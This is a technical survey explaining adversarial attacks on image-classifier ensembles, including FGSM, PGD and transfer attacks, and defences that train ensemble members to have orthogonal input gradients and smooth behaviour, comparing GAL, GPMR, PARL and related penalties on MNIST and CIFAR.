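# Training adversarially robust ensembles with orthogonal gradients and smooth members

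## Adversarial perturbations, ensembles and transfer between models

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier return the wrong label. For example, a network may correctly label a photograph of a panda but mistake it for another animal after an attacker alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and it persists, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

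An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into one answer. Ensembles do well on ordinary data because members with unrelated errors correct one another. Much of this benefit disappears against an attacker, because a perturbation that fools one member tends to fool the others. Researchers have tried to reduce this shared weakness in two main ways. One is to train the members to be sensitive to input changes in different directions, so that their gradients are orthogonal. The other is to make each member smooth, so that its output or its gradient varies slowly with the input. *TRS* (2021) combines the two.

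### Budgets, gradients and attacks

A classifier F assigns the label F(x) to an input x whose true label is y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, with size at most a perturbation budget ε, such that F(x + δ) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, F(x + δ) must be one particular wrong label. The size of δ is measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

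Budgets in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are on different scales. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 lets each number change by up to about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps. If every number changes by the full 0.01, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55.

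To find a good δ, most attacks use the model's loss J(x, y), which grows as the prediction gets worse. Training lowers this loss by changing the model's weights, while an attacker raises it by changing the input. The input gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

Why tiny changes suffice is easiest to see in a linear model, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out. Suppose the score is w·x, with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is still only ε, but its effect grows with the number of inputs. With n = 3,072, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the score moves by about 3. Deep networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same trick to work on them,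 and this gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget ε in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

FGSM relies on the gradient at x for the whole length of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack:

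xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the ε limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within this limit. The method has changed little since. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses one random start, a step size of 0.25ε and a further clip that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

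How close PGD comes to the worst perturbation has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places but at nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Their finding is limited to the networks they examined and may not hold for a model with misleading gradients.

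FGSM and PGD need a model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks when the attacker runs them on the target itself. An attacker without access to the target's parameters can still train a substitute model, run PGD on it and submit the result to the target. This black-box transfer attack is normally weaker than a white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images, and it was 46% accurate under their strongest white-box attack and 64% accurate under a transfer attack.

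For an ensemble, transfer between members matters even in the white-box case. An attacker who knows every member's weights still has to find a single δ that fools enough members at once, and how many are enough depends on the rule that combines their predictions.

### Three ways to combine members

Averaging is the most common way to combine the members' outputs. The ensemble adds up their probabilities or their logits (the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities) and returns the label with the highest total. *E-SMAD* (2026), a defence, averages logits because a vote discards how confident each member is. To fool an averaging ensemble, an attacker only has to make the total for some wrong label exceed the total for the right one.

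In a majority vote, each member predicts one label and the ensemble outputs the most common one. With three members, the attacker must fool at least two. The third rule picks a member at random for each query. *ATHENA* (2020) uses this rule as a baseline because its expected performance is the average of the members' performances. A perturbation that fools one of three members succeeds one time in three. If the attacker can resubmit the same image and the system picks a new member each time, the probability of at least one success in five tries is about 87%.

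Suppose an attack leaves three members with margins of 2, 2 and −5 points for the right label over its nearest rival. The margins sum to −1, so averaging gives the wrong label, but a majority vote is still correct because two of the three members are right. With margins of −1, −1 and 4, averaging gives the right label and a majority vote does not.

The first pattern occurs in practice. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) combined three CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different form of adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs), and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Summing the logits gave a robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) of 51.9%, lower than the best single member's 54.86%. On the perturbed images, two members were right about 66% of the time and the third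 only 48.8%, and the third's confident errors made the sum wrong too. A majority vote of the same three networks reached 57.4%.

Much of that gap came from the mismatch between members. When Devvrit and colleagues built ensembles from five kinds of network with nearly equal robustness, the best summed ensemble reached 57.9% and the best vote 59.17%. A vote is also harder to test fairly. Its output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient and the attacker must use a differentiable substitute. The attacker can, for example, attack the summed logits or, at each step, the correct member that is least confident. A poor substitute makes the vote look more robust than it is, so Devvrit and colleagues tried several and reported the lowest accuracy.

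### Joint and conditional transferability

Let δ be a perturbation that an attacker has computed against model F, and let G be another model. *TRS* defines transfer on a given input by four conditions: F and G are both right on x, and both wrong on x + δ. The share of all inputs that meet these conditions is the joint transferability:

Pr[ F(x) = G(x) = y, F(x + δ) ≠ y, G(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, prefers a conditional rate, which looks only at inputs where both models were right to begin with and the attack on F succeeded:

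Pr[ G(x + δ) ≠ y | F(x) = G(x) = y, F(x + δ) ≠ y ]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test images, both models classify the same 900 correctly. The attack fools F on 600 of those 900, and 240 of the 600 perturbed images also fool G. Joint transferability is 240/1,000, or 24%. Conditional transferability is 240/600, or 40%.

Now suppose that new training makes F harder to fool, so that the attack succeeds on 300 images instead of 600, and that 120 of these also fool G. The joint rate has halved to 12%, but the conditional rate is still 40%, because a perturbation that fools F is as likely to fool G as before. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny chooses the conditional rate because the joint rate mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack. The joint rate is still useful in practice because it measures how often both models fail together, but a fall in it does not prove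 that the models have become more different.

### Two properties called smoothness

"Smooth" has two meanings in this literature, and results about one do not automatically hold for the other.

The first concerns the value of a function. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can then change the output by at most Lε. The second meaning concerns the gradient. A model is β-smooth if

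‖∇ₓJ(x₁, y) − ∇ₓJ(x₂, y)‖₂ ≤ β ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂

for every pair of inputs and every label. This limits curvature. If an attacker extrapolates the loss in a straight line from x, the true loss at an ℓ2 distance ε differs from the forecast by at most βε²/2.

A linear function can have a large Lipschitz constant even though its gradient never changes. For f(x) = w·x the gradient is w everywhere, so β = 0, the smallest possible value. The Lipschitz constant is the length of w, which can be anything. If it is 100, a perturbation of length 0.01 can change the output by 1. Such a function is easy to attack, because an attacker who computes the gradient once knows it everywhere. The function 0.001 · sin(1000x) is the opposite case. Its slope never exceeds 1 and its value stays within 0.001 of zero, but β is 1,000, and the gradient at one point is almost no help in predicting the gradient a short distance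 away.

Szegedy and colleagues showed that the Lipschitz constant of a deep network is at most the product of its layers' constants. They calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. These multiply to roughly 790,000. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but this one is too large to do so. It does not prove that they exist either, since the real function may be far less steep than the bound allows.

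### How transfer came to light, and why it happens

A perturbation that fools one network can also fool another trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then perturbed test images just enough for a network from the first half to get all of them wrong. A network of the same design from the second half misclassified 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they lengthened the same perturbations, from about 0.06 to 0.1 in average distortion per pixel, the second network's error rose to 43%, while noise of the larger size produced only 2.7%.

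The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ensemble of twelve networks on MNIST with different random seeds and attacked it using FGSM with ε = 0.25. The ensemble's error was 91.1% when the perturbations targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when they targeted only one. Using the other eleven networks in the attack therefore raised the error by about three percentage points.

*TRS* uses a more demanding test. The attacker doesn't know the target's parameters and trains three substitute ensembles, of 3, 5 and 8 members, in the standard way. The attacker then runs 50-step PGD on each substitute from three random starts with each of two loss functions, for 18 attempts per image. The attack counts as successful if any attempt succeeds. A standard ensemble, trained only for accuracy, had the following results on CIFAR-10.

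| ℓ∞ budget ε | Accuracy of the standard ensemble |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 94.1% |
| 0.01 | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.0% |

At ε = 0.01, attacks made without access to the ensemble's gradients caused it to misclassify about nine in ten of the images it had classified correctly. The conditions somewhat favoured the attacker because all the experiments used the same small base network, ResNet-20, which made the substitute models similar to the target. Still, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes transferability as generally high and attacks as largely independent of the type of model.

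Adversarial examples transfer partly because models trained on the same task have decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, in nearly the same places. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared several networks' boundaries on one plane and gave their similarity as a partial reason for transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between two models' boundaries. On MNIST, the first model's boundary was an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the second model's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation that goes slightly past the first boundary therefore crosses the second too, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they lengthened their perturbations.

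The shared weakness also spans more than one direction. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 mutually orthogonal perturbations per image that fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were much lower, 15 and 2.

Researchers disagree more about why the boundaries should coincide. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on one task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the cause is in the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and any model trained only for accuracy will use them. To test this, they perturbed training images until a standard network assigned each one to some other class, then relabelled the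 image with that class, so that the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still did well on ordinary test images with their true labels, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. If two models learn the same brittle patterns, the same perturbations will fool both.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that these patterns are of little use in other kinds of training, such as contrastive learning or diffusion models, and calls them shortcuts specific to one training paradigm. This objection narrows the general claim about features, but it is weaker against the explanation of transfer within an ensemble, because the members usually learn from the same labelled data and can take the same shortcuts.

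However, adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples for a linear model did not fool a quadratic model, and vice versa, although neither model was robust by itself.

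## Making the members' input gradients orthogonal

Since two vulnerable models need not share adversarial examples, an ensemble might be more robust if its members were trained to have different weaknesses. Input gradients offer a convenient way to do this. If two members have parallel gradients, one small step raises both losses as fast as possible. If the gradients are orthogonal, a small step along one barely changes the other member's loss, so the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between two directions.

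### The cost of fooling several linear members

Suppose an ensemble has N linear members. Each gives a wrong answer once its loss has risen by m, each has an input gradient gᵢ of length l, and every pair of gradients has the same cosine similarity S. An attacker can fool one member by moving the input a distance m/l along that member's gradient. The attacker can fool all N members with one perturbation δ only if gᵢ·δ ≥ m for every i.

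Adding up these N conditions gives G·δ ≥ Nm, where G is the sum of the gradients. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so δ must be at least Nm/‖G‖ long. The length of G depends on the cosine:

‖G‖² = N l² + N(N − 1) l² S = N l² (1 + (N − 1)S)

and therefore

‖δ‖₂ ≥ (m/l) · √( N / (1 + (N − 1)S) )

A perturbation in the direction of G reaches this limit exactly, because it raises every member's loss by the same amount. With orthogonal gradients, S is zero and the attacker needs √N times the budget that fools one member. In *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues proved the formula for gradients of equal length with the same angle between every pair. For any other set of gradients, the smallest angle between two of them and the greatest length give a lower bound on the budget the attacker needs.

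The gain depends on how the ensemble combines its members. Averaging these linear members gives the same gain as requiring the attacker to fool all of them, because the averaged loss has gradient G/N and raising it by m takes a perturbation of length Nm/‖G‖. A majority vote is easier to fool. With three members, the attacker needs to fool only two, so the formula for N = 2 applies. The table gives the budget for three members as a multiple of the budget for one.

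| Cosine S between gradients | All three members, or their average | Two of three, enough to win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| −0.25 | 2.45 | 1.63 |
| −0.5 | impossible | 2.00 |

With random selection, the attacker's chance of success rises with the number of members the perturbation fools. If the gradients are orthogonal, a perturbation of length m/l fools one of the three members, and one √2 times as long can fool two. The attacker needs one √3 times as long to fool all three and be certain of success.

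In the last row the three gradients cancel, so G is zero and no direction raises all three losses. The cosine in that row is also the lowest that three equally spaced gradients can have. Since ‖G‖² cannot be negative, S cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), which is −1 for two members, −0.5 for three and −0.25 for five. This limit approaches zero as members are added. With orthogonal gradients, the budget an attacker needs also grows slowly with the number of members. Four members double it, and a tenfold increase would take a hundred.

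Unequal gradient lengths can cancel the benefit of orthogonality. For example, three orthogonal members might have gradients of length 10, 1 and 1, and each fail once its loss has risen by 1. Averaging them fails at a perturbation of length 3/√102, or about 0.30, because raising the first member's loss by about 3 raises the average loss by about 1. Either of the other two members alone would withstand any perturbation shorter than 1. A majority vote of the three withstands perturbations up to a length of about 1.0, because the attacker must still fool one of the two members with smaller gradients.

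### Limits on each pixel

All of this concerns the ℓ2 norm, but most attacks in this literature limit the change to each pixel separately. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker can raise a linear loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries, as in the linear example behind FGSM. Raising a second member's loss as well requires conflicting changes only at pixels where the two members' gradients have opposite signs.

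Suppose two members classify four-pixel images and have the gradients (1,1,0,0)/√2 and (0,0,1,1)/√2, which are orthogonal and have length 1. An attacker can raise the first member's loss by m by moving the first two pixels by 0.71m each. Moving the other two pixels by the same amount raises the second member's loss by m without increasing the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, since that norm counts only the largest change. The attacker can therefore fool both members within the ℓ∞ limit needed to fool one, so orthogonality gives no protection here.

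The gradients (1,1,1,1)/2 and (1,1,−1,−1)/2 are also orthogonal, but with this pair the attacker needs twice the single-member budget to fool both members. Either member alone fails when all four pixels move by 0.5m. Changing the third and fourth pixels doesn't help fool both, because any increase in one member's loss is matched by a decrease in the other's. The first two pixels must therefore each move by m. In the ℓ2 norm, the factor would be √2 for both this pair and the previous one.

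For the average of two linear members with equal margins and equal ℓ1 norms, the ℓ∞ factor is

( ‖g₁‖₁ + ‖g₂‖₁ ) / ‖g₁ + g₂‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute entries. It comes to 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. For dense gradients with unrelated entries it is about √2, so the ℓ2 result is a fair guide in that case. It is a poor guide if training drives the members to rely on separate parts of the image, which is one easy way to make a cosine zero. The penalties that researchers have used are all built on cosines, and none of them distinguishes between these two kinds of orthogonality.

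### How many directions the members share

An attacker can also use directions other than the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues counted the orthogonal perturbations that fool a network, using a method based on the following lemma. For a gradient g and a number α between 0 and 1, at most 1/α² mutually orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of at least α with g (or the number of input dimensions, if that is smaller). This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, since the squared cosines of g with a set of orthogonal directions sum to at most 1. If the attacker can use perturbations three times as long as the shortest one that fools a linear model, every direction with a cosine of at least 1/3 with the gradient also works, and up to nine of these can be mutually orthogonal.

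The argument extends to N linear members. A direction that works against all N must align with the summed gradient G more closely, by a factor of √(N/(1 + (N − 1)S)), than a direction that works against one member must align with that member's gradient. The number of shared orthogonal directions therefore falls by the square of that factor. Suppose the gradients are orthogonal. With a budget three times the single-member minimum, there are nine directions for one member, four for two members and three for three members. At least one shared direction remains until the budget drops below √N times that minimum.

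In real networks, these directions span whole regions of adversarial inputs. Tramèr and colleagues drew random combinations, each with an ℓ2 length of 5, of the perturbations they had found for a fully connected MNIST network. These fooled that network 99% of the time and a second network 89% of the time. For the two convolutional networks, which shared far fewer directions, the rates were still 80% and 63%. The trade-off is similar under an ℓ∞ limit. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) constructs k orthogonal perturbations that change every pixel by the full budget and each keep 1/√k of the maximum possible alignment with the signs of the gradient.

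Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured the volume of the shared region. Their gradient diversity rating is the fraction of all directions that lower every member's confidence in the right label, averaged over test images. For two members whose gradients form an angle θ, the rating is (π − θ)/2π, which gives 1/2 for identical members, 1/4 for orthogonal gradients and 0 for opposite ones. For N members with orthogonal gradients, it is 1/2ᴺ.

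Volume and budget can give very different impressions of robustness. For ten orthogonal members, only one direction in 1,024 harms them all, so random noise would rarely do so. But an attacker who computes gradients can find the best direction, and needs only √10 (about 3.2) times the budget for one member. Adam and Speciel point out other limits of the rating. Three copies of one adversarially trained model have the worst possible rating, 1/2, but may well be more robust than three different standard models with a rating near 1/8. A set of models that each return a fixed label, whatever the input, is useless but has a perfect rating of 0.

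They also trained three-member ensembles on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and mixed members from different ensembles to get a range of ratings. Ensembles with lower ratings tended to be harder to fool. However, they counted an attack as successful only if all three members gave the same wrong label, which is harder to achieve than fooling the members' average or vote. PGD often succeeded at the larger budgets regardless of the rating, and they ran it on only 500 images.

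### Gradients before any penalty

A penalty on the cosine can help only if the cosine is high to begin with, and the evidence on whether it is high is mixed. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, the cosines between different networks' gradients were all close to zero. Adam and Speciel also expect two networks with different random starting weights to have roughly orthogonal gradients. But Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *PARL*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their starting weights, and in their example, a photograph of a frog, the gradients pointed in almost the same direction. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, retrained small networks with one hidden layer from random starts on five tabular data sets and found average squared cosines between 0.8 and 1.

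*Delving* found near-zero cosines between the gradients of different networks, yet adversarial examples still transferred between them, which is a problem for the whole approach. Part of the explanation may be that the cosines were small but not zero. In the linear approximation, a perturbation along one member's gradient affects a second member S times as much, so with S = 0.05 it fools both if it is twenty times as long as the minimum needed to fool the first. The rest of the explanation must be how the gradients change away from the original image.

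Some experiments do show a close link between the cosine of the members' gradients and the transfer of attacks. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) trained 16 pairs of LeNets, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. They pushed the members' gradients towards orthogonal in eight pairs and towards parallel in the other eight. They attacked one member of each pair with many small gradient steps. The median rate of what they call relevant transfer to the other member was about 17% for the orthogonal pairs and about 92% for the parallel ones.

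The low figure depends on the attacker ignoring the second model. In the same work, Adam and colleagues defended a LeNet by inserting noise-removing networks at random between its layers, which gives a family of models with differing gradients. They tested it with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses optimisation to look for small perturbations that fool a model. Perturbations made against the undefended network succeeded on the randomised version 14% of the time, while those made against the randomised version itself succeeded 98.4% of the time. An iterative attack can step against one model, then another, and end at a point that fools both, even if their gradients were orthogonal at the start.

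### Signed, absolute and squared cosines

Ross and colleagues came to gradient penalties from a different problem. They wanted ensembles whose members would disagree on data unlike the training set, and they called two models f and g locally independent if moving the input in the direction that raises g fastest leaves f unchanged. For a step of size ε this direction is approximately ∇g, and a first-order expansion gives

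f(x + ε∇g) − f(x) ≈ ε ∇f · ∇g

The change is zero when the gradients are orthogonal. Dividing by the gradients' lengths and squaring gives the penalty that they added to the ordinary training loss for each pair of members:

λ · cos²(∇f, ∇g)

They also derived it from probability. Adding tiny Gaussian noise to the input changes f and g by Gaussian amounts whose correlation is this cosine, so orthogonal gradients make the two changes statistically independent. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the same squared cosine as a general way to diversify an ensemble.

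The method's inventors trained on the half of each data set nearest the origin and tested on the outer half. On one set of radar readings, the method raised the area under the ROC curve (a measure of ranking quality that is 1 for a perfect classifier) to 0.96, from 0.87 with random restarts. On three of the other four sets, it raised the area by 0.01 or not at all. Their experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

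For defence, most later work used the signed cosine between gradients instead of its square. The signed cosine is lowest when the gradients are opposed, so that a step that raises one member's loss lowers the other's. A squared or absolute cosine is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal and penalises opposed gradients as much as parallel ones, which suits a designer who wants independence. With two linear members, the signed version makes it harder for an attacker to fool both at once. But if two opposed gradients of equal length cancel in the average, the ensemble's gradient is zero at that point. An attack that starts there has no direction to follow, although a successful perturbation may exist nearby, which is a form of gradient masking.

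The absolute and squared penalties also differ in strength when the cosine S is close to zero. The slope of |S| has magnitude 1 however small S gets, while the slope of S² is 2S. At S = 0.05 the squared penalty's slope is a tenth as large, so it has little effect on members that start out almost orthogonal.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, introduced the gradient alignment loss, or GAL. They wanted to reduce the largest cosine among all pairs, and replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation that is easier to minimise. With Jᵢ as the loss of member i, the total is

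(1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ + λ · log Σᵢ﹤ⱼ exp( cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) )

The exponential gives the most similar pair the greatest weight. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, that weight is at most e² (about 7.4) times that of the least similar pair, and in practice the penalty acts on all pairs together.

Joint gradient phase and magnitude regularisation (GPMR), which Dabouei and colleagues proposed the next year, aims at the best attainable angle directly. It also equalises the lengths of the gradients, so that the attacker cannot concentrate on one steep member. The two terms are

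L_div = (2/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ( cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) + 1/(N − 1) )²

L_eq = (1/N) Σᵢ ( ‖gᵢ‖ − average length )²

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the predicted class's score instead of the loss. Dabouei and colleagues criticise GAL for pulling every cosine towards −1, a value the cosines cannot all reach with three or more members, and they blame this for the unstable training they observed. This objection is weaker than it seems, because GAL has the same ideal arrangement as GPMR. The cosines cannot sum to less than −N/2, and for a given sum the log-sum-exp is lowest when they are all equal. The instability could also have come from the weights, which on CIFAR-10 were 0.5 for GAL and 0.04 for their own direction term.

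The pairwise adversarially robust loss of Alam and colleagues, PARL, extends the comparison to the inside of the networks. For each chosen layer, it takes the input gradient of the sum of that layer's outputs, hᵢₖ for layer k of member i, and adds the cosines over layers and pairs:

γ₁ Σᵢ Jᵢ + γ₂ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Σₖ cos(hᵢₖ, hⱼₖ)

*Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest version. It adds the gradient dispersion term λ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) to the summed losses. For three members, this sum of cosines has its minimum at the same 120-degree arrangement as the other versions. With four members, it reaches its minimum even when two share one gradient and the other two share its exact opposite. GAL and GPMR penalise that arrangement.

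Adam and Speciel criticize pairwise cosine penalties more broadly. These penalties push the gradients into one regular arrangement, although with three or more gradients, many less regular arrangements also leave no direction that harms every member. And as N grows, the best attainable cosine approaches zero, a value they believe separately trained members already have.

### One training step

With three members and a batch of 64 images, every member classifies the whole batch, which gives three losses per image. The program propagates each loss back to the pixels to get three input gradients per image, each a list of 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10. It computes the three pairwise cosines for every image, turns them into the penalty, and adds it to the ordinary losses. Finally, it differentiates the total with respect to all the members' weights and updates them together.

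The last operation is the expensive one. The penalty depends on the weights through the input gradients, which are themselves derivatives, so the program has to differentiate a differentiation. It never writes out the full table of second derivatives, with one entry for every pairing of a weight and a pixel. Instead it runs backpropagation a second time, through the calculation that produced the input gradients. For the first member this second pass starts from

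∂cos(g₁, g₂)/∂g₁ = ( ĝ₂ − S ĝ₁ ) / ‖g₁‖

where ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ are the gradients scaled to length 1. The update turns g₁ away from the part of g₂ that it does not already contain. The division by ‖g₁‖ causes trouble on images that a member already classifies with near certainty. Their loss gradients are almost zero, so the direction is mostly noise and the correction can be very large. Ross and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of the cosine to keep the calculation stable.

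Comparing more pairs adds little computation. The program computes each member's gradient once and reuses it for every pair, so the number of gradient computations grows in proportion to N, as Alam and colleagues note. The second pass can add much more. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient penalties could double the training time per batch, but on their own hardware, an epoch (one run through the training data) for three networks on CIFAR-100 took 703 seconds with the dispersion term, about thirteen times the 54 seconds it took without the term.

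The usual activation function, ReLU, makes the problem worse. It passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so its derivative is zero for any negative input. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that this fills the input gradients with zeros. Where one gradient has a zero, the product in the cosine is also zero, so the penalty provides no training signal there. They report that this kept the networks from training, so they used leaky ReLU instead, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. Sparse gradients can also become orthogonal by having their non-zero entries at different pixels, which doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attack.

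A network of leaky ReLUs is still piecewise linear, like one of ordinary ReLUs, and the slope of every unit is constant within each piece. The second pass can therefore adjust how strongly the active units count, but it gives no information about which units would switch on or off after a small change in the weights or the input.

### Results with the four penalties

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against black-box transfer attacks. They attacked ensembles of five networks using a substitute ensemble with the same design and training data. For five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, the most effective of five attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for a standard ensemble and 50.0% for the GAL ensemble. At ε = 0.09, these accuracies were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL also lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. Ensemble adversarial training, an existing defence that adds images perturbed against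 a separate fixed network to the training data, was more robust than GAL at ε = 0.03, with 65.9% accuracy by itself and 71.3% when combined with GAL.

They also searched for orthogonal perturbations that fool the ensemble and found them less often after training with GAL. This supports the idea that the penalty shrinks the shared region, but they tested only one set of budgets and one network design.

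Dabouei and colleagues ran the harder white-box test, attacking ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at ε = 0.01. Accuracy under attack was 23.1% for a standard ensemble, 36.9% with GAL and 64.9% with GPMR. GPMR barely affected clean performance, with an error of 7.22% compared with 6.94% for the standard ensemble and 9.16% for GAL. However, ten steps is a short attack, and longer attacks have since lowered the accuracy figures for several similar defences, including GAL.

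Dabouei and colleagues' measurements also show where the linear theory fails. They divided the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that fooled an ensemble of four by the shortest that fooled its most robust member. The ratio was 2.75 on MNIST, 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100, all above the value of 2 for orthogonal gradients. By the formula, a ratio of 2.5 corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.12. Yet they describe their measured cosines as close to the best attainable value, which is −0.33 for four members. Even at −0.3, the formula predicts a ratio above six. The attack evidently found shorter perturbations than the linear theory predicts from the gradients at the original image.

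The term that equalises the gradient lengths was essential. Without it, successful attacks on ensembles of two, three and four networks fooled on average only 58%, 37% and 34% of the members. For each image, the attacker targeted one or two steep members, which outweighed the rest, as in the example with gradient lengths 10, 1 and 1.

Alam and colleagues used longer attacks and larger perturbation budgets, running PGD for 50 steps with ten random restarts. They combined three ResNet-20s by majority vote and penalised the first seven convolutional layers. In a black-box transfer attack with PGD at ε = 0.07 on CIFAR-10, the PARL ensemble was 15.65% accurate, compared with 7.64% for their own implementation of GAL and 1.57% for an unprotected ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the PARL ensemble was 21.49% accurate and the unprotected ensemble 5.39%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and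 more than three on CIFAR-100.

The number of penalised layers controlled the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to transfer attacks. With three layers instead of seven, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered from 91.09% to 92.45%, but accuracy under transfer attack dropped significantly. Alam and colleagues describe PARL's robustness to white-box attacks as still quite low. They expected this because the penalty makes the members' weaknesses differ but doesn't remove them.

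Huang and colleagues propose a gradient penalty, but their evidence is the least favourable to such penalties. They paired the dispersion term with a form of dropout that makes each member rely on features with a different range of activation strengths. They obtained the following results on CIFAR-100, using three ResNet-18s and white-box PGD at ε = 0.02.

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
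| Standard | 2.88% |
| Gradient dispersion only | 2.45% |
| Diversified dropout only | 22.43% |
| Both | 29.88% |

The gradient term did not help by itself, but it added about seven points when combined with the dropout, with the thirteenfold increase in time. Its weight was 0.01, far below the 0.5 in GAL, so a stronger penalty might have helped more. *TRS* includes a separate ablation with the cosine penalty alone.

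The combined result deserves some caution. For ensembles of five, single-step FGSM at ε = 0.02 left 49.85% accuracy when the attacker used the ensemble's own gradients, but 45.62% when the attacker used a substitute of a different design. The attacker with full knowledge should do better, as it did against the standard ensemble, where accuracy was 23.96% with the ensemble's own gradients and 42.93% with the substitute. Because the substitute did better against the defended ensemble, that ensemble's gradients may be misleading the attack.

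### Away from the training points

All these penalties measure the angle between gradients at particular inputs, usually the training images, whereas an attack ends somewhere else. Ross and colleagues' derivation makes the restriction explicit, because it holds as the step size goes to zero. A simple case shows how quickly the angle can change. Let two members have the losses

J₁ = x₁ and J₂ = x₂ + 50x₁²

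At the origin the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal, so a cosine penalty has nothing left to correct. Moving 0.1 along the first gradient raises J₁ by 0.1. It also raises J₂ by 0.5, though J₂ would not change if its gradient were constant, so an attacker who targets only the first member does more damage to the second. At the new point the second gradient is (10, 1), and its cosine with the first is 0.995.

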